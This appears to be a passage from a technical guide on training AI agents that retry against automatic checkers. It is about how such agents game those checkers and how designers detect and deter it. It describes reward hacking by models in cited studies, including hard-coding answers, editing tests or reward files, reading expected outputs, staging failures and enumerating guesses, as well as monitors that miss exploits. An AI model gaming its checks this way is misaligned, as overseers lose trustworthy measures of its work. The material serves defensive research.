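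Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, because models trained without it, such as GPT-4o and the Ministral-3 family, gave none. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models gave no shortcuts despite having such training. However, the third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B for longer and gave 13 shortcuts.

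A training experiment by Helff and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the stricter checker that renames objects. They measured the rewards from both checkers throughout each run, on a scale up to 10. In the run trained with the original checker, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The original checker's reward then kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the run trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment appears to include only one run per checker and covers only one kind of puzzle, but it shows that training with a loose checker can produce this shortcut and that a stricter checker can prevent it.

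Decay, penalties and limits on attempts have no effect on this behaviour, because the labels are already in the puzzle and the agent succeeds on its first attempt. The designer has to change what the checker tests. Renaming would not catch every false rule, because an answer that lists the exact combination of colours and lengths in each eastbound train would still pass. Testing the rule on new trains would catch such an answer, just as the private tests described earlier catch programs that only return the expected outputs of the visible tests.

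### How a submission limit changes a score

An agent can also use a checker to choose among many serious solutions. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an early example. OpenAI entered its o1-ioi system in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest with six problems and a maximum of 600 points. The contest counts the best result on each part of a problem, so a rejected submission doesn't lower the score, but contestants can make only 50 submissions per problem.

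The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part, grouped those that gave identical outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, marking down groups it had already tried. OpenAI compared this with two alternatives.

| Submissions per problem | Method of selection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random | 156 |
| 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 |
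| 10,000 | None | 362 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions, the system only had to write a good program somewhere among them, and the contest's checker would find it. With 50, it also had to recognise which programs were good. If one program in 1,000 is correct, 50 random submissions include a correct one only 5% of the time, while 10,000 almost certainly do.

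The scores of 362 and 213 therefore measure different abilities, and both are valid as long as the reader knows the submission limit. OpenAI's later model o3 reached gold without the relaxed limit, scoring 396 with 50 submissions and a simpler selection method. Newer results still depend on such limits. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a model solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, with up to 1,000 submissions per problem, but only eight within 100.

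Limiting submissions during training gives the agent a reason to test its own work first. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes another hand-designed system that groups programs and takes one from each group in turn. OpenAI observed o3 checking its solutions without such a procedure, by writing slow but simple programs and comparing their outputs with those of its faster ones. That habit is useful in deployment, when no contest checker is available.

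### Scoring by the number of actions

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, uses a charge instead of a low limit to discourage brute force. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games, each with several levels, that test how well an agent learns an unfamiliar environment. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. The score for a completed level is

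(human actions ÷ agent actions)².

Ten people try each game, and the human figure for a level is the upper-median number of actions among those who complete it. The score is the square of the ratio between the human figure and the agent's number of actions. If the human figure is 10, an agent that needs 20 actions scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%, compared with 50% and 10% if the ratio were not squared. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the square as a quadratic penalty on exploration.

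People are also new to each game, so their figure includes the exploration they needed. An agent that explores as efficiently as they did is therefore not penalized. A designer could adapt this idea by measuring how many test runs a competent engineer needs for each bug and penalizing the agent only for extra runs.

Later levels count for more because an agent can sometimes complete the first by chance. In a game with five levels, the level scores are multiplied by weights of 1 to 5, and the total is divided by 15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human figure scores 0.25 on that level. If it does so on the last two levels but matches the human figure on the first three, its game score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5)/15 = 55%. An agent that completes only the first level scores at most 1/15, or about 7%.

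The foundation also stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as a human on a level. This saves computing costs and hardly changes the score, because a later success would earn only 4%. During development, the foundation rejected levels that a random player could solve more than once in 10,000 tries, although it allowed some lucky wins on opening levels.

A cap on extra credit for beating the human figure keeps one accidental exploit from dominating a game's score. The text gives the cap as 115% for a level, but the printed formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%.

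Only actions that affect the game count, not reasoning, calls to other software or retries inside the model. An agent can therefore search in its own simulation of the game for any length of time without adding to its count. It must first learn enough about the real game to build that simulation, which makes this kind of search more useful than blind trial and error.

The same formula would not fully remove the reward for guessing from a short list. If a person needs one attempt, success on the first, second, third or fourth attempt earns 1, 0.25, 0.11 or 0.06. An agent that tries four options one by one therefore averages 0.36, compared with 0.25 if it guesses only once. With *m* options, guessing earns at most about 1.64/*m* on average, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches 1.64. Brute force earns little only when there are many options, so the foundation also has to keep random players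 from winning.

### What each defence costs

The defences below address different weaknesses, and most of them take away something the agent could have learned from.

| Defence | What it prevents | Loss of learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Code written only for the visible tests | The agent can't diagnose hidden failures |
| Altered tests or new inputs | Memorised or listed answers | None if the new expected results are right |
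| Coarser verdicts | Working out answers from partial scores | Near misses look like complete failures |
| Query limits | Long searches against the checker | Fewer late successes |
| Separate final check | Solutions that fit only the feedback | No chance to repair a solution that fails it |

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) combines several of these defences in a benchmark of 69 programming tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, and the agent builds each step on its own earlier code. The agent can often run public checks, but the final grading mostly uses hidden ones. In one page-layout task, two public tests and 22 hidden tests covered floating elements. One agent passed every public test but still calculated the sizes of these elements incorrectly.

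Hiding tests makes such mistakes harder to repair, but perhaps only slightly. In the competitive programming experiment by Gehring and colleagues, adding failures from private tests to the feedback did not reliably help. An agent that can write its own tests or consult a specification has other ways to find the mistake.

Altered tests interfere least with learning, because genuine solutions still pass them. Official test suites are often public, so Zeng and colleagues also grade solutions on versions of the tests with changed values and recalculated results. For tasks that require faster code, they generate new inputs during grading. In an earlier version of one such task, a program that stored its answers to repeated inputs appeared to be 194 times faster than the original, while the reference solution was 38 times faster. Changing the inputs on every timed call removed this advantage. The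 designer needs a reliable way to calculate the new results, since an error would penalise correct solutions.

Coarser verdicts can leave hard tasks without a training signal. Zeng and colleagues count a task as solved only if every step passes. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, passed 57% of steps but solved whole tasks in only 18.5% of runs. On 68% of the tasks, none of its four runs succeeded. If a trainer used this verdict as its only reward and sampled groups of four, those tasks would provide no training signal. A separate verdict for each step would provide much more signal, and the hidden tests within each step could still be all-or-nothing.

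Coarse feedback can hinder an agent less when the agent has its own data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents eight machine-learning tasks. The agents trained models and submitted them for evaluation on hidden data. In one condition they received a numerical score, and in the other they learned only whether the model had beaten the previous best. The one-bit feedback worked as well as full scores or better. But the agents could also measure their progress on training data, and an agent answering a mathematics question may have nothing similar.

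One-bit feedback also lets researchers calculate how far measured accuracy could be from true accuracy. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of replies. Once the training data and random choices are fixed, each sequence leads to only one final model. Bertran and colleagues use this count to show that, with 5,000 hidden examples, accuracy measured at the seventh improvement is within 4.7 percentage points of true accuracy at 95% confidence. When they gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded improvements scored over 10% better on that data than on separate data.

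Query limits reduce what the agent can learn about the checker, but they also reduce the number of successful episodes, as the earlier comparison of one and four attempts showed. A limit that allows enough queries for honest work may also allow enough for exploitation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let nine research agents submit predictions to a scoring service without limit, and some found ways to cheat, such as repeatedly picking lucky random seeds. They report that a limit suppressed the cheating only when it was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still cheated in the same ways.

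With a separate final check, the reward depends on tests that run once at the end, like the private tests in the experiment by Gehring and colleagues. However, a patch may pass the tests used for feedback and fail the final ones, and the agent then gets no explanation for the failure. The final tests also become less independent during training. If a bug comes up ten times with eight episodes each, the trainer uses 80 final verdicts on it, and the model can gradually learn that bug's answers. The designer therefore needs to test the finished agent on other bugs that never affect training.

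All of these defences assume that the checker works. Retries make its mistakes matter more, because each attempt is another chance to find one. If a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps submitting wrong answers has an 8% chance of getting one accepted within four attempts and a 64% chance within 50. Errors can also be systematic, which makes them easier for the agent to learn. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found a systematic error that depended on the size of the number in a mathematics answer. It also found that reliability varied by 41 percentage points among widely used checkers, mostly because of how they handled spaces.

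Agents may also be able to attack the program that runs the tests. When Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat their own graders, one submission passed by changing the file that held its reward, and another read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. They now run the agent's code without permission to read those outputs or write to the reward file. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for loopholes before training by giving the checker many deliberately faulty answers. For the code-fixing agent, these could include an empty patch, a patch that prints the expected outputs, and one that makes the tests stop early. The designer should also submit several correct patches written in different ways to see whether the checker rejects any.

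## Checking a trained agent for real self-correction

The training reward can't show whether an agent has learned to correct itself, because a successful exploit also raises the reward. Designers need other measurements, taken the same way throughout training.

### What to measure during training

For the code-fixing agent, the designer could keep 200 bugs out of training and run the agent on them before training and every 50 steps afterwards. Each bug gets two runs. In the first, the agent has its usual four attempts and sees a failing test after each rejection. In the second, it is told in the prompt that it has only one attempt. A separate set of hidden tests that earn no reward also grades every submission. In both runs, the agent should choose its actions as it will in deployment, since the code-repair controller may have looked worse in testing partly because it always took its most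 likely action there.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible exploit | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy and wrong-to-right rate | The first falls while the second rises | Staged failures or dependence on feedback | Bolder first patches that reveal more |
| Near-identical calls with no change in between | Their share rises | Tool-call spam | Tests that fail at random |
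| Episodes that end at the limit | Their share rises | Spam, or avoiding the end of the episode | More persistence on hard bugs |
| Different answers within an episode | Their number rises, but they ignore the feedback | Enumeration | Honest search with little feedback |
| Acceptance by the visible and held-out checkers | The gap widens | Solutions fitted to the visible checker | Visible tests that miss special cases |

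The fourth measure requires reading some transcripts, because counting different answers can't distinguish guessing from search. For a sample of retries, the designer can check whether the new patch changes code that the failing test had run. Some patches will do so by luck, and the designer can estimate how many by pairing each patch with a failing test from another episode on the same bug. If the real pairs pass this check no more often than the mismatched pairs, the agent is probably ignoring its feedback.

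### When many calls are legitimate

A high number of calls is weak evidence of spam. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma and colleagues also counted how often Claude Opus 4.8 called a formal verifier while it worked on 500 software issues. In the setting below, they told the agent which functions and files to change. It had to write a specification, an implementation that the verifier accepted and a matching patch.

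| Verifier | Average calls per issue | Calls accepted | Issues passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 2.1 | 60% | 89.6% |
| Nagini | 4.0 | 35% | 92.0% |
| Velvet | 8.9 | 17% | 91.8% |

The agent made about six calls for each acceptance with Velvet and 1.7 with Lean, but it passed slightly more issues with Velvet. Ma and colleagues attribute the extra calls to Velvet's error messages. Lean lists the goals that remain unproved, while Velvet often reports only that its search did not converge, which gives the agent little guidance. A limit of five calls would have cut short more than half of the Velvet episodes.

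Averages also hide a few very long episodes. When the agent received a correct specification for Nagini, it made a median of one call per episode but a mean of about 3.5, because a minority of episodes needed many more and one needed 88. Designers should plot the whole distribution and read the longest episodes.

Other provers have similar figures. *M2F* (2026) reports 283 verifier calls for 96 solved proofs, or 2.95 per proof. People also call verifiers often. Experts in *What's in a Proof?* (2025) averaged 3.39 calls a minute in one proof language and 9.11 in another. In the second language, two experts each made more than 30 calls in every quarter of a task, but another completed both tasks with at most half as many.

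Evaluators should therefore compare the trained agent's number of calls with the untrained agent's on the same tasks and with the same tools. A rise is worth investigating if the agent makes the extra calls without having changed the code, or if their results don't affect its next edit.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the code-fixing agent earns 1 for an accepted patch and another 0.5 if the checker rejected an earlier patch for the same bug. The figures below are invented results for the 200 held-out bugs. In this example, the hidden tests always agree with the checker.

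| Measure | Before training | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.625 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy with one attempt allowed | 41% | 47% | 31% |
| First-attempt accuracy with four allowed | 40% | 48% | 30% |
| Final accuracy with four allowed | 55% | 70% | 72% |
| Recovery after a failed first attempt | 25% | 42% | 60% |

Every measure improves up to step 200. After that, the reward keeps rising while accuracy with one attempt falls by 16 points. With 200 bugs, chance could explain a difference of up to about ten points between two independent samples, so this fall is probably real.

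The reward equals final accuracy plus a bonus of half the share of bugs solved after a rejection. Between steps 200 and 400, the reward rises by 0.12. Only 0.02 of that comes from solving more bugs, and the other 0.10 comes from the bonus. Splitting the reward is quick, so it is worth plotting each term separately from the start.

Reward and accuracy have diverged in the same way in real runs. The SQL agent trained without decay earned more reward while its single-attempt accuracy fell below the untrained model's. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that earned separate rewards for correct answers and for good habits such as citing evidence. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its training score rose to about 0.50 while its average exact-match score on held-out questions fell from about 26.8 to 19.9. The agent was making only about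 one search per question at that point, so counting tool calls would not have revealed the problem.

The run later collapsed, with answers so long that they were cut off. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the collapse happened again, and he concluded that the reward was causing it. This is one person's account of his own runs, but it illustrates the problem with changing a setting before testing the explanation.

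### Tests that separate the explanations

In the invented example, the agent might be staging failures, depending on test reports or enumerating likely patches. Four changes to the test conditions should affect these behaviours differently. The predictions below follow from how each behaviour works, but no experiment comparing all three has confirmed them.

| Change | Dependence on feedback | Staged failures | Enumeration |
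|---|---|---|---|
| Allow one attempt | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy may return | Accuracy stays low |
| Replace the report with irrelevant text | Recovery drops sharply | Recovery hardly changes | Recovery hardly changes |
| Start from another model's error | Repairs many | Repairs fewer than its own | Succeeds only by guessing |
| Allow more attempts | Gains soon level off | Gains soon level off | Gains continue while options remain |

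The monitoring runs already include the first test. An agent that is holding back a working patch should submit it when it won't get another attempt, so the 31% result is evidence against staging. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the agent may have learned to submit a bad patch first regardless of the budget stated in the prompt.

For the second test, the designer saves the 140 failed first attempts from step 400 and restarts the agent from each, replacing the real report with one from an unrelated bug. Suppose the agent now recovers in 15% of cases instead of 60%. It recovers in 18% when told only that the attempt failed, so the unrelated report did little to mislead it. An agent that already had the right patch wouldn't need the real report, but most of the original recoveries depended on it.

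For the third, the designer gives each version of the agent the same 100 failed patches from another model, with their test reports. The step-200 version repairs 41 and the step-400 version repairs 55, so the agent has become better at repair. This test can mislead if used alone. In the SCoRe experiments, a model trained on stored mistakes repaired another model's programs well but made its own answers worse.

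Finally, suppose the agent solves 62% of the bugs with two attempts, 72% with four and 73% with eight. If it were just enumerating possible fixes, it would probably have kept solving more bugs with more attempts. The transcripts also show that the agent had run a passing version before submitting a failing one in only three of the 84 recoveries.

These results suggest that the agent depends on feedback. It submits a rough patch to get a report, then repairs it well, and the bonus rewards this more than a careful first patch. The designer could remove the bonus, add a mild decay and some single-attempt episodes, and restart training from step 200, when the agent still wrote better first patches. If the diagnosis is right, single-attempt accuracy should stop falling, and the agent should still repair the other model's patches at least as often as it did at step 200.

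### How well detectors find exploits

A model can use an exploit without breaking any instruction. NIST, the US standards agency, judges whether a model cheated on an evaluation by whether its solution violates the evaluator's intent. A score obtained in an unintended way may not measure the intended skill, even if the model had no reason to think the method was forbidden. By this standard, enumeration is an exploit even when the rules allow every attempt.

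Most research on detection concerns tampering with tests or writing answers to fit them, and very little concerns retries. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They looked for two exploits, hard-coded answers and altered tests, and also recorded heuristics that fail in general, such as printing 0 for every large input.

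Each problem had up to ten hidden tests. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were exploits, three were heuristics, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed the hidden tests as well. Some attempts at hard-coding failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to programs that passed those tests would have missed them.

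A language model, GPT-5, did better as a judge, reading only the problem and the final program. Among 308 programs, it missed two of the 12 confirmed exploits and raised three false alarms. Both misses involved problems with incorrect tests. The people who confirmed the exploits mostly checked programs that some detector had already flagged, so they may have missed others. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that judges have done much worse on larger code bases.

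To detect staged failures, a judge would also need the transcript of the earlier attempts. Gabor and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may have used more exploits and heuristics because it edits often and keeps getting reminders that tests are failing, but they did not test this.

The agents also hard-coded answers more often when the tests were faulty. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, they did so in 22% to 44% of cases, compared with 0% to 2.1% on the rest. Nine problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but removing problems with faulty tests from training is an obvious first step.

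Two detectors can also give very different exploit rates for the same model. According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests on 5% of tasks chosen because they invite exploits, while a classifier flagged 14%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. A designer tracking an exploit rate over time should use the same detector throughout.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) avoided needing a judge in *Countdown-Code* by using a task whose true result is easy to check. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the file that tests its answer. The visible reward depends on that test. A hidden reward comes from checking the answer against the original puzzle, so the gap between the two rewards measures cheating directly.

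Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning alone. The others were then warmed up on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. The filter for these solutions kept everything that passed the visible test, including the 1.2% that cheated. After this warm-up and further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles. Designers who warm up an agent on successful retries face the same risk and should filter those retries with the held-out checker.

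Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by making the test accept everything, while Qwen2.5-3B changed the target to a number it could reach and never touched the test file. A monitor that watched only the test file would have missed all of the smaller model's cheating. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, where 38% of the larger model's programs that passed the visible tests were exploits, up from 3% before any of this training. None of these experiments allowed a retry.

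*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) covers longer tasks, such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The exploits include skipping required steps, reading answers from the grader's files and tampering with tests. Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained from the same base model as R1-Zero but with much less emphasis on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two also differ in other parts of their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

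Hardening the environment reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). The changes included protecting the grading files, limiting which files the agent could read, requiring strict output formats and checking each step. Exploit rates rose on harder versions of the tasks, reaching 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models that had shown no exploits before. Those two increases could be chance, but no model's rate fell. Finding no exploits on easy bugs is therefore weak evidence that there will be none on hard ones.

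Thaman's detector applies fixed rules to the logs. He checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. But finding none in 50 is compatible with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is close to the average exploit rate before hardening. The agents also got no second try after a failed submission, so the benchmark doesn't measure staging or enumeration across attempts.

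### Penalising or discarding detected exploits

When a monitor finds an exploit during training, the designer can reduce the reward for it or discard the episode. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, which was still more than the 0 for an ordinary failure. At 0.75, an agent that can always cheat earns more by cheating unless its honest attempts succeed at least 75% of the time. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it further. Removing the cheating examples before the warm-up worked best, with cheating near zero and about 78% of puzzles solved. Strict instructions against tampering also reduced cheating, but the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

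Another experiment compared penalising detected exploits with discarding them. Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems where its code could replace the function that ran the tests. Without a countermeasure, the trained model exploited this in about 79% of its answers. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced the rate to about zero and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. Discarding was slightly less effective because it removes the reward for an exploit without discouraging related behaviour. The model increasingly replaced the test function even in answers that were correct anyway, which the monitor did not discard.

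With less accurate monitors, penalizing flagged episodes still prevented exploits more often than discarding them, but it did more harm to learning, because a penalty for a false alarm discourages legitimate code, while discarding only wastes the episode. At equal monitor accuracy, the models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. One monitor, a language-model judge, caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits but was right only about half the time overall. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but with discarding, two of three runs ended with the model using the exploit. Both methods reduced learning considerably with this monitor.

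A small penalty can also fail because the monitor misses some exploits. In one run, it missed 10% of them. Correct answers and missed exploits earned 3.5, while honest failures and caught exploits earned 0.5. An exploit therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure, and the model learned to exploit.

The penalty must be large enough that exploiting scores lower on average than failing honestly. Let *S* be the extra reward for success over failure, *r* the share of exploits that the monitor catches, and *P* the amount by which a caught exploit scores below an honest failure. The penalty is large enough when *rP* > (1 − *r*)*S*. With *S* = 3 and *r* = 0.9, *P* must be more than 0.33. If the monitor catches only half of the exploits, *P* must be more than 3, and each false alarm then lowers the score of an honest success by more than 6 points.

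Monitors can also get worse during training. In the runs where the exploit took over, their accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made many more mistakes. There were too few runs to show that the model was learning to evade the monitor, but designers should keep checking samples of the monitor's verdicts by hand.

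Whether to penalise an exploit by an agent that retries depends on how clearly the record shows it. A program can detect, with few mistakes, when an agent reruns tests on unchanged code, so a penalty is reasonable. A monitor for staged failures, where the agent fails on purpose to be rewarded for the fix, would often flag honest repairs too, and penalising those would discourage the self-correction that retries were supposed to teach. In that case, it is safer to change the rewards so that failing first earns nothing extra.
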